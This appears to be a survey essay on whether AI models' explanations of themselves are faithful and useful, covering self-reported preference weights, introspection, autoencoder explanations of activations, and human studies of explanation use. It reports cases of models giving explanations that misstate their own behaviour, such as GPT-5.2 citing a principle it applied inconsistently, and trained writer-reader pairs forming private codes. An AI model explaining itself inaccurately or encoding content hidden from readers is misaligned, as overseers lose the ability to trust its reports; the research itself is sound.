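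The explanations also reflected behaviour that the model learned from other data. Guo and colleagues trained it to answer nonsense questions that came with hints, but gave it no explanations for those questions. It then correctly explained the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of new ones. A model without this extra training explained the resulting behaviour only at chance level.

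This seems to require labels that are mostly true of the current model. When Guo and colleagues replaced some labels with random wrong ones, the effect held with 70% of labels correct but collapsed with 60%. Yet it also survived training on a Llama model's labels, which matched Qwen's only 53% of the time, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Perhaps another model's behaviour misleads less than random errors do. A test of different learning rates also suggested that agreement between the labels and the model isn't the full explanation.

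Scoring explanations by behaviour also means they only have to describe which outputs follow from which inputs. Two models that respond identically to every removed hint would still have the same target texts, as in the third premise, but the models do not differ in what those texts are meant to describe. The drawback is that each explanation covers only one change to one prompt.

### Reporting the weights of a decision

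*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) calls explanations of this kind counterfactual and contrasts them with property explanations, which describe what many cases have in common. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested something close to property explanations. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each one five random weights for attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. They scored each option as a weighted sum of its attributes, as in linear regression. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per shopper, without showing the models the weights.

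After training, each model made new choices, and a logistic regression estimated the weights that best explained those choices. In separate conversations, the model had to report its five weights as numbers from −100 to 100. It couldn't infer these weights from its earlier choices, which it could no longer access, or from common sense, because a shopper was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

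| Correlation between reported weights and weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the shoppers' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other shoppers | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 for about 56%. The reports are far less exact than a regression's coefficients, but the best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is only about 0.80. The further training also raised the correlation for 100 new shoppers whose preferences the models had never learned from examples, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. For these shoppers, the "true" weights come from a regression fitted to the choices, so the reports may describe that regression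 accurately while missing whatever in the choices isn't linear.

Five numbers are enough here because the experiment taught the models a function with five parameters. The result shows that a language model with a vast number of parameters can sometimes describe a small function it has learned, but not that it could describe the rest of what it computes.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are sceptical of many claims about self-report. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal numbers, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well. They accept that Plunkett and colleagues ruled out this shortcut, but note that the reports may still come from stored knowledge about the model's preferences, not from monitoring the decision as it happens. (Other studies disturb a model's internal numbers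 and ask it where. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that a simple classifier could locate such disturbances at above-chance rates even in untrained networks, so success there doesn't show that a model can describe its computation.)

Stored knowledge would be good enough for someone who only wants the weights, as long as it is correct. But a model's reports can fail to match its choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and saved copies during training. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.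 Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well but never reported them accurately. Those with four and eight billion parameters ended with negative correlations, so their reports tended to reverse their preferences.

Where the model stores the preferences seems to matter. A 14-billion-parameter model reported them much more accurately when Atkinson and colleagues restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suspect that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough.

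This suggested a test that doesn't depend on reading the reports. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which trained components contributed to the choices and which to the reports. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. Accurate reporters therefore seem to rely more on the same components for both tasks. Imitating people's explanations doesn't require this link between text and computation. But the two groups overlap, so a low score can't show that a particular model's report is wrong. A model could also report its weights correctly using components that play no part in its choices.

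## Testing whether the words match the model

If a model reports its preferences correctly, but through components that play no part in its choices, its description of its behaviour is still accurate. Whether it is also faithful depends on the definition. Here, an explanation is faithful if its content agrees with what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set a higher bar by saying that an explanation should reflect the reasoning process behind a prediction. They found that many tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The spring-simulation networks are a counterexample, because they gave the same outputs whether they looked back two steps or three.

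An explanation can be plausible, meaning convincing to people, without being faithful to the model, and it can be faithful without being plausible. The house-price formula, 50 + 1.2 × area − 0.8 × age + 30 × garden, in thousands of pounds, subtracts £800 for every year of age. "Age matters less once a home is already old" is therefore false of the formula, although it sounds plausible. The formula also predicts a price of £50,000 for a new home with no garden and no floor area, so a faithful description of that prediction would sound absurd.

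Like Luo and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one that a judge takes for a model's actual reasoning about whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings at all, because people who understood the model well enough to rate the explanation wouldn't need it. (This applies to networks more than to regressions, since anyone who can read a three-term formula can check a sentence against it.)

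An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

A faithful text may also be incomplete. "The predicted price is higher with a garden" is true but leaves out nearly everything else in the formula.

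### The faithfulness gap

For models that are formulas, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, turn faithfulness into a number. If $f$ is the model and $g$ is the function that a text implies, the faithfulness gap is

$$\delta(g,f) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |g(x) - f(x)|$$

This is the largest difference between the two outputs over the set of allowed inputs, $\mathcal{X}$. The text counts as faithful if this difference is no larger than a chosen tolerance, $\tau$.

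Suppose a text rounds the £1,200 per square metre to £1,000 and gets everything else right, and $\mathcal{X}$ covers homes of 40 to 150 m². If the text starts from a price of £50,000 at zero floor area, the gap is £30,000, at 150 m². If it starts from the 80 m² home, the gap is only £14,000, because the error builds up over 70 m² instead of 150. Extending $\mathcal{X}$ to include a 400 m² farmhouse raises the two gaps to £80,000 and £64,000. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of inputs it covers.

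Taking the maximum is strict, since one bad input is enough to fail a text. With an average, a text can pass despite a few bad inputs. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, had language models investigate functions and describe them in words and code. For numeric functions, they accepted the code if its mean squared error was below a tenth of the function's own mean square, over inputs from −128 to 128. Some of the functions behaved differently in a short interval. Suppose a function returns the absolute value of $x$, except between 0 and 10, where it returns 64. The description "the absolute value of $x$" would pass with a score of about 0.02, under the limit of 0.1, yet its faithfulness gap is 64. Schwettmann and colleagues found that descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. Even their best system, which used a 2023 language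 model, failed on 48% of functions.

The gap also exists only if the text implies a function. "The predicted price is higher with a garden" doesn't imply any particular price, so the tester must either fail the text or guess the missing numbers. A failing score therefore doesn't show whether the text was false or just incomplete.

### From a formula to text and back

Mayrhuber and colleagues tested how much detail a description needs before a formula can be recovered from it. They fitted formulas to five datasets by symbolic regression. One language model, the explainer, received a formula and described it in words. A second, the validator, received the description and wrote the formula it implied. A program then compared the outputs of the two formulas on 200 inputs spread uniformly over the allowed range.

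A run passed if the largest difference was at most $0.02\,\sigma_y$, or 2% of the standard deviation of the outcome. Otherwise the validator had a second try, this time with its wrong formula and the size of its error in the prompt. If that failed too, the explainer wrote a more detailed text. There were five levels of detail, and the counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Level | What the text should cover | Runs that passed at this level |
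|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overall trend and direction of effects | 10 |
| 1 | Each term and the direction of its effect | 133 |
| 2 | Relative size of the effects | 33 |
| 3 | Nonlinear effects and interactions | 23 |
| 4 | Full term-by-term mathematical account | 11 |
| | Never passed | 40 |

Each dataset had ten fitted formulas, and each formula went through the process five times, for a total of 250 runs. The overall pass rate was 84%, but it varied widely between datasets. In the next table, size is again the number of nodes, and R² is the share of variation in the data that the formula accounts for.

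| Dataset | Size | R² | Pass rate | Median level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (medical data) | 9 to 13 | 0.40 to 0.45 | 80% | 1 |
| Friedman #1 (synthetic) | 12 to 17 | 0.70 to 0.79 | 62% | 2 |
| Friedman #2 (synthetic) | 3 | 0.997 | 100% | 1 |
| Synthetic polynomial | 7 | 0.990 | 88% | 2 |
| Synthetic trigonometric | 5 to 17 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 90% | 1 |

Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the link was weak. The correlation between a formula's size and the level of detail it needed was 0.28, so size accounts for only about 8% of the variation in level. In four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas.

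The true link could be stronger than the measured correlation, because the formulas covered a narrow range of sizes, from 3 to 17 nodes, and runs that never passed have no level, so the correlation presumably excludes them. Nearly half of those runs (19 of 40) came from Friedman #1, where every formula had at least 12 nodes.

### What a pass shows

A pass shows that a language model could approximately recover the formula from the text, in some cases with a hint about its first error. Few explanations of models are tested this strictly. The test should catch a reversed sign or a missing term if the mistake changes the output by more than the tolerance.

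But the largest difference on 200 inputs is only a lower bound on the gap. If a text leaves out an exception that covers 1% of the input range, the sample will miss it 13% of the time. For an exception that covers 0.5%, the figure is 37%. This probably matters little for short, smooth formulas but much more for a neural network, whose output may change sharply within a small region.

Most passes came at level 1, which is odd because that level requires each term and its direction, but not amounts. This makes sense for $x_1 \cdot x_2$, the formula that every Friedman #2 fit produced, because it has no coefficients to recover. But the diabetes formulas are linear, and nobody can get a coefficient from a statement that the output rises with some input. The explainer must often have included numbers that the level didn't require, or quoted the formula.

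A text is sure to pass if it quotes the formula. Reading out a 15-node formula symbol by symbol gives a gap of zero, but it doesn't help someone who couldn't use the formula itself. The levels are meant to keep the text simple, but no step checks whether the text is easier to understand than the formula. Mayrhuber and colleagues tested no human readers and leave that to future work.

Both roles also used the same small model, Llama 3 8B, with different instructions. If both copies take "a moderate effect" to mean a coefficient of 0.5, the text will pass even though a person would find no number in it. A weak validator can also misread accurate texts, which may explain some of the 40 failures. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on mathematical statements in the formal language Lean, where a round trip scored 0.65 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, and a rival method scored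 0.85.

The test also doesn't cover anything in the text that isn't in the rebuilt formula. For example, a text might say that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are multiplied because one is a price and the other a quantity. Even if that reason were false, the validator would still write $x_1 \cdot x_2$ and the text would pass.

### Faithful accounts of poor models

The trigonometric formulas accounted for at most 30% of the variation in their data, yet 90% of the runs passed. Mayrhuber and colleagues consider this desirable, since users get an accurate description of what the model computes even if the model is bad. That seems right, although the tolerance may have raised the pass rate. The tolerance is 2% of the data's standard deviation, and the outputs of a poorly fitting formula usually vary much less than the data do. For a formula with an R² of 0.12, the tolerance is nearly 6% of the standard deviation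 of the formula's outputs, so the test was up to three times as lenient for these formulas as for ones that fit well.

Friedman #2 is more deceptive because the formula fits almost perfectly. The data come from

$$\sqrt{x_0^2 + \left(x_1 x_2 - \frac{1}{x_1 x_3}\right)^2}$$

but the search chose $x_1 \cdot x_2$ every time, and all 50 runs passed. A reader of such a text learns, correctly, that the model ignores $x_0$, and may conclude, wrongly, that $x_0$ has no effect on the outcome. When $x_2$ is zero, the model's output is zero, while the true value is at least as large as $x_0$. The round trip can't detect this, because it never compares the formula with the data.

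### Rebuilding a network's internal state

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to work together as a natural language autoencoder. The first copy learned to turn an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer, into a short text. The second learned to rebuild the activation from that text. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective of rebuilding the activation does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

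A pass is weaker evidence here than it is for a formula. The validator's formula makes predictions, so a false statement about an effect should lead to wrong outputs. An activation is only a state, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify a state while describing it wrongly. In their example, a text lists words on which a state is active, such as "sorry", and also describes the state as the model's decision to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about a decision could be false without lowering the score.

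In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took texts about a Qwen model's activations and replaced their specific claims, one at a time, with false ones. Only about 2% of the claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive, but the reconstruction score mostly reflected the general topic.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, experimenters started training from deliberately false summaries. The resulting system captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for one that started from ordinary summaries, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. But the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word may carry much of the information.

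Dingeto also trained pairs of writers and readers on artificial data where the true content was known. The pairs developed private codes, in which the reader relied on false words. Replacing the reader with one trained separately exposed the codes. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Mayrhuber and colleagues could make the same swap by using a different model as the validator. Nobody trained their two roles together, so private codes are less likely, but that does not make shared habits of wording less likely.

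### Predicting outputs on new inputs

Many texts imply no formula but still help someone predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 language models that answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, which differed in at most two features. They did so with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

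$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions about a model from 80% to 84%, the gain is 20%, because a fifth of the errors are gone. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained real information about their behaviour. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one of these, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

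This test misses false statements that don't affect the predictions, and errors about inputs unlike those in the sample. It can't distinguish two accounts of the model's steps that lead to the same outputs. The score also depends on who is predicting. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training a model to explain itself produced explanations that helped weak predictors and misled strong ones.

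A predictor may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of a classification task and the names of the classes. On several datasets, the language models predicted over 70% of a classifier's decisions, in samples where always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation was one that revealed the hidden names.

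Explanations that reveal the answer are an even bigger problem when the task is to predict the output being explained. The human-written explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) therefore groups explanations by whether they reveal the answer and averages their benefit across the two groups.

### Changing the part that the text describes

Researchers can test a claim that some part of the input or the model matters by changing that part and checking whether the output changes as claimed. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this for inputs. It measures how much changing one concept in a question affects a model's answers, and compares that effect with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered.

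The same approach works inside a network. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first identifies the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. When the researchers suppressed the internal feature for Texas and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This would probably not have happened if the explanation had been wrong.

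Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined an intervention with their round trip. A text about a half-finished couplet suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

When a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, researchers can also edit the reasoning. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) uses the term "causal faithfulness" only when the answer depends on the written reasoning. An explanation written after the answer can't have this property, even if it is accurate.

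An intervention tests only the claim about the part that changed, so it doesn't detect errors elsewhere in the text. Changing one thing at a time can also miss interactions. In the house-price model with an interaction, "each square metre adds £1,200" passes every test on homes without gardens but is wrong for homes with them. Even a successful intervention doesn't establish what to call the part. Šekrst and Geld note that if changing a state alters the model's choice, the state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular output.

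### Measuring the information in a text

*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to evaluate text explanations. It defines an explanation's relevance as the information it carries about the input, and its informativeness as the information it carries about the output. To estimate informativeness, Zhu and Rudzicz train a predictor to guess the output from the explanation and compare its performance with that of a predictor given only noise.

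These scores can expose a text vague enough to fit any case, but they don't measure whether a text is true. Suppose a generator always wrote "raises the price" when an input lowered it, and "lowers the price" when an input raised it. Its texts would be wrong, yet they would carry as much information as correct ones, because a predictor could learn to swap the two phrases. A text also scores well on informativeness if it just repeats the output. In the experiment, ChatGPT explained the correct answers from e-SNLI, so the scores did not involve any classifier's decisions.

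### Testing the tests

Researchers can check a faithfulness test if they know in advance which explanations are faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such cases by altering what a model treats as fact. In one version, the capital of France is Berlin, and in another it is London. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is the capital" is a faithful explanation only for the first. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one.

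Researchers tried seven tests on two models and four tasks, and none reliably beat the 50% expected from guessing. The most dependable test, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Tests with yes-or-no results scored near zero, presumably because they usually gave both explanations the same score. The alterations may not always have worked, especially in a task about analogies, so some of the poor results may not be due to the tests.

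The tests also seem to measure different things. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) trained models to do better on one test of their written reasoning and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other tests.

Checking a test is much easier for formulas because the correct account is available. Anyone could take an exact text, reverse a sign or drop an interaction, and count how often the altered text fails the round trip. Mayrhuber and colleagues report an 84% pass rate but no such check, so they give no estimate of how many faulty texts would also have passed.

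## How much explanation a reader can use

An explanation can pass every test of whether it matches the model and still be useless to its reader. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers look at what readers can do with an explanation. Readers may want to predict the model's output for a new case, notice when an output is wrong, contest a decision or change the outcome.

These tasks need different texts, even for a tiny model. Here is an invented credit scorecard, which is a regression with its terms converted to points:

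$$\text{score} = (40 - 10 \times \text{late payments}) + \text{savings in dollars}/100$$

The first part, for payment history, can't fall below zero, and the second can't rise above 40. The lender approves anyone with at least 50 points. Maria has made two late payments in the past two years and has $1,000 in savings. She gets 20 + 10 = 30 points, so the lender refuses her.

| Task | A text that helps with it |
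|---|---|
| Predict another applicant's score | Payment history gives 40 points, minus 10 per late payment. Savings add 1 point per $100, up to 40. |
| Notice a wrong output | The score ignores income, and a payment one day late counts the same as one that never arrived. |
| Contest the decision | The lender's records show late payments in March and June, and savings of $1,000. |
| Change the outcome | With the same payment history and $3,000 in savings, Maria would have passed. |

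Maria could work out the last text from the first text and the pass mark. But the formula doesn't contain the lender's records, so she can't learn from it that the June payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The second text covers what the formula leaves out, which translating its terms wouldn't reveal.

Contesting a decision may take the least understanding. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts discussed explanations under European data protection law. One said that customers could contest a decision without understanding a SHAP chart, because they would at least know where to inquire further.

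Most experiments measure the first task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses the term "forward simulation accuracy" for the share of test cases in which a person correctly predicts a model's decision from the explanation. This makes simulatability measurable, although the study notes that prediction is only one of several abilities that make up understanding.

### Two coefficients or eight

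In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, using linear regression models that predicted apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups used a model with either two or eight inputs and either visible or hidden coefficients, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and for ordinary apartments the two models gave the same predictions when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

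The smaller model's prediction is $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. The instructions also explain this in plain English, but one sentence, "Each bathroom is worth $350,000", leaves out the word "predicted".

Participants guessed what the model would predict for ten ordinary apartments. The group that saw two coefficients came closest, while the group that saw all eight did worst, even compared with the groups that saw none. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

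The eight coefficients were enough to calculate the prediction exactly, but readers probably found the sum too long or lost track of which terms mattered. An explanation that left out the six extra inputs would have lost little, because those inputs barely improved the model's accuracy. The experiments don't show where between two and eight inputs readers begin to struggle, though, and the longer model also had a confusing negative coefficient for the total number of rooms.

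### The cost of a longer text

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured in finer detail how length makes explanations harder to use. They tested lists of rules describing which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so prior knowledge didn't help. Depending on the question, participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would change the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions.

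| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more repeat of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts separately instead of writing them out in place | 7.9 | 13.0 |

A concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. Each new concept cost about as much time as five or six extra lines. (The effects of lines and items were statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and repeats had no significant effect in either.)

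The last row is surprising because participants were faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination each time, even though naming the combination makes each rule shorter. Replacing part of the house-price formula with $u$ shortened it in the same way, and this result suggests that the shorter version could take longer to use, which a word count would not show.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. The lists also had at most ten lines, apart from definitions, and the study had used practice questions to screen out most of the people who struggled.

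The type of question also mattered. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change would alter the answer than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused applicant usually wants to know whether a change would alter the decision. If the lender has already worked out that $3,000 in savings would be enough, telling Maria so is kinder than giving her the rules.

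### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people noticed bad predictions. They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model predicted a price of about $1.5 million because the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million.

In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the coefficients show where the excess comes from. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared.

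The fourth experiment suggests why. It involved 800 people and only the two-input model. Half of the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning didn't mention the formula. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the price if they hadn't seen the warning, but made no significant difference if they had. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

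The formula was useful to the researchers, however. They had found the model's weakness by reading its coefficient for bathrooms, and they designed the strange apartments around it. They had time and expertise and were looking for a flaw, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

Seeing the formula also didn't lead people to follow the model more closely when it was right. On ordinary apartments, the estimates of participants who saw two coefficients differed from the model's price by about as much as those of participants who saw an eight-input model with hidden coefficients. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model. In the first experiment, the two-coefficient group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but this didn't show in their estimates.

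### Liking a text and understanding it

Confidence and satisfaction are easier to measure than any of these abilities, and many studies of generated text measure little else. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) were an early exception with *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*. They trained a neural network on German credit data and explained one refusal with LIME, which uses a linear regression as a local surrogate. Of their 39 participants, 16 saw LIME's weights in a table and 23 read a generated text about the same nine inputs.

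| Measure | Table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.63 | 4.35 |
| Identified the most influential input | 81% | 91% |
| Correct about inputs that favoured credit | 90% | 64% |
| Correct about inputs that counted against it | 93% | 83% |
| Agreement that the decision was close (1 is correct, 5 is worst) | 2.00 | 1.30 |

The differences in the first, third and last rows are statistically significant. The text group felt they understood more, but they did much worse at identifying the inputs that favoured credit. A reader could find these inputs in the table by looking for numbers without a minus sign, but in the text they were in the last sentence, after two paragraphs about reasons for refusal.

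The text group did better at judging whether the decision was close, probably because the text included the fact that 81% of the total influence was towards refusal. Readers of the table would have had to calculate this from nine decimals. So the text helped when the program had done some arithmetic for the reader, but it made searching harder. With so few participants and only one explained decision, this is at most suggestive.

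Forrest and colleagues had deliberately chosen an applicant whom the network refused even though the data recorded a good outcome. They didn't ask whether participants would challenge the decision, but later proposed that as a better question. Participants could also have noticed that a history of delayed payments had counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

Newer studies use language models to write the text, but some still rely on ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people seven charts, each with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) similarly reports clear gains in ratings for lay readers and little gain for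 experts.

Truss and colleagues didn't test what people had understood, or whether they trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones. Some of the extra trust may also have come from reported accuracy gains, which give people a reason to trust the system but don't explain how the model reached its output. The prompt asked GPT-5.6 Sol to include accuracy improvements from the source studies, so the text about a faulty circuit board included a statement that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

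When researchers measure both, the two can differ. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age for people to claim US retirement benefits, then took a test without help. During practice, one group got no explanations. A second read empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The third read reasons, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

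On the test, the choices of the group with useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 for the group with empty explanations and 2.87 for the group with none. The useful explanations clearly beat the empty ones. Compared with no explanation, they significantly raised the bonuses participants earned but did not significantly reduce the error in years. Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the assistant.

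Ratings weren't worthless in this study. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings for how much the explanations had helped, with a correlation of −0.32 between rating and error. But this accounts for only about 10% of the variation, and the ratings may partly reflect how well people felt they had done. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, ratings followed response times closely, so people disliked the rules that slowed them down. Participants there gave each rating immediately after using the rules to answer a question, which may be a better moment to ask than after merely reading a text. (They were also paid per task, so slow rules cost them money.)

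Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as stand-ins for readers and asked them to judge how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was. The models were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP values and accuracy figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had a fluent narrative of the same information, which isn't a significant difference. The narratives didn't improve accuracy on any of four other tasks, and on one they made the models less likely to flag forecasts for inputs unlike the training data. People might benefit more from the narratives, since many can't read a table of SHAP values as a language model can.

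### Answers that the text doesn't contain

A reader can also use a text for a task it wasn't written for. If Maria reads only that the lender's records show two late payments and $1,000 in savings, she may conclude from their order that the late payments did more damage.

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about how they draw conclusions from a model's explanations. The participants looked at three explanations of a neural network's decision about a credit card limit, one at a time, and answered questions that the explanation sometimes couldn't settle. They generally read an explanation correctly when it contained the information they needed, but when it didn't, they often made up an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that. For example, some participants judged how important an input was from features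 of a curve that showed how the score would change with that input.

More explanations didn't reliably fix this. Some participants kept their original misreading even with a dashboard of all three explanations and a chatbot that chose the right one for each question. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first says why the current explanation can't answer the question, then supplies one that can. In a study with 316 people, this significantly improved their ability to recognize conclusions that an explanation didn't support.

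This is a reason to make the text slightly longer. The sentence "This list does not show how much each item counted" adds nothing about the model, but it could stop Maria from drawing the wrong conclusion.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have been turning scorecards into short texts for decades, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give refused applicants reasons. BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action* quotes the central requirement, that the reasons must be specific and the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, so "You scored 30 and needed 50" would be a true but insufficient explanation of Maria's refusal.

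The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9*, as in force in August 2026, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

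The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation has the same example in the notes to the official sample forms.

A scorecard may have a dozen factors, so the lender needs a way to choose the principal ones. The CFPB describes two:

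1. Find the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.
2. Find the factors on which they fall furthest below the average for all applicants.

Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results to either of these. Suppose applicants who just passed averaged 35 points for payment history and 15 for savings. A lender might instead consider measuring from the maximum, which is 40 points for each.

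| Factor | Maria's points | Below the average | Below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Savings | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| First reason | | Payment history | Savings |

Both columns use the same model, applicant and points, but the first reason differs. The CFPB doesn't name distance from the maximum as a method, and in this example using it reverses the order given by the first method the CFPB names.

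Measuring from the maximum also produces a bad explanation. Someone with average savings is 25 points below the maximum, so savings would be the first reason given for refusing them unless they had made at least three late payments. Most refused applicants would be told that their savings were the main problem, even if their savings were average.

The two named methods can also rank the reasons differently. If all applicants averaged only 22 points for payment history and 15 for savings, Maria would be 2 points below average on the first and 5 below on the second, so savings would come first. The lender may use either method. Under the second method, each shortfall is the factor's SHAP value with the sign reversed, at least when each factor has its own points, as here. Choosing a method therefore means choosing a reference case, the same choice that moved the garden up and down the list of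 reasons for a house's price.

Maria's notice could list only "payment history" and "savings". That is faithful to the scorecard, and it may prompt her to check her payment record for mistakes. But she couldn't use it to predict any score or to learn that another $2,000 in savings would be enough. If payment history comes first, she may think she can only wait for the late payments to drop out of the two-year window.

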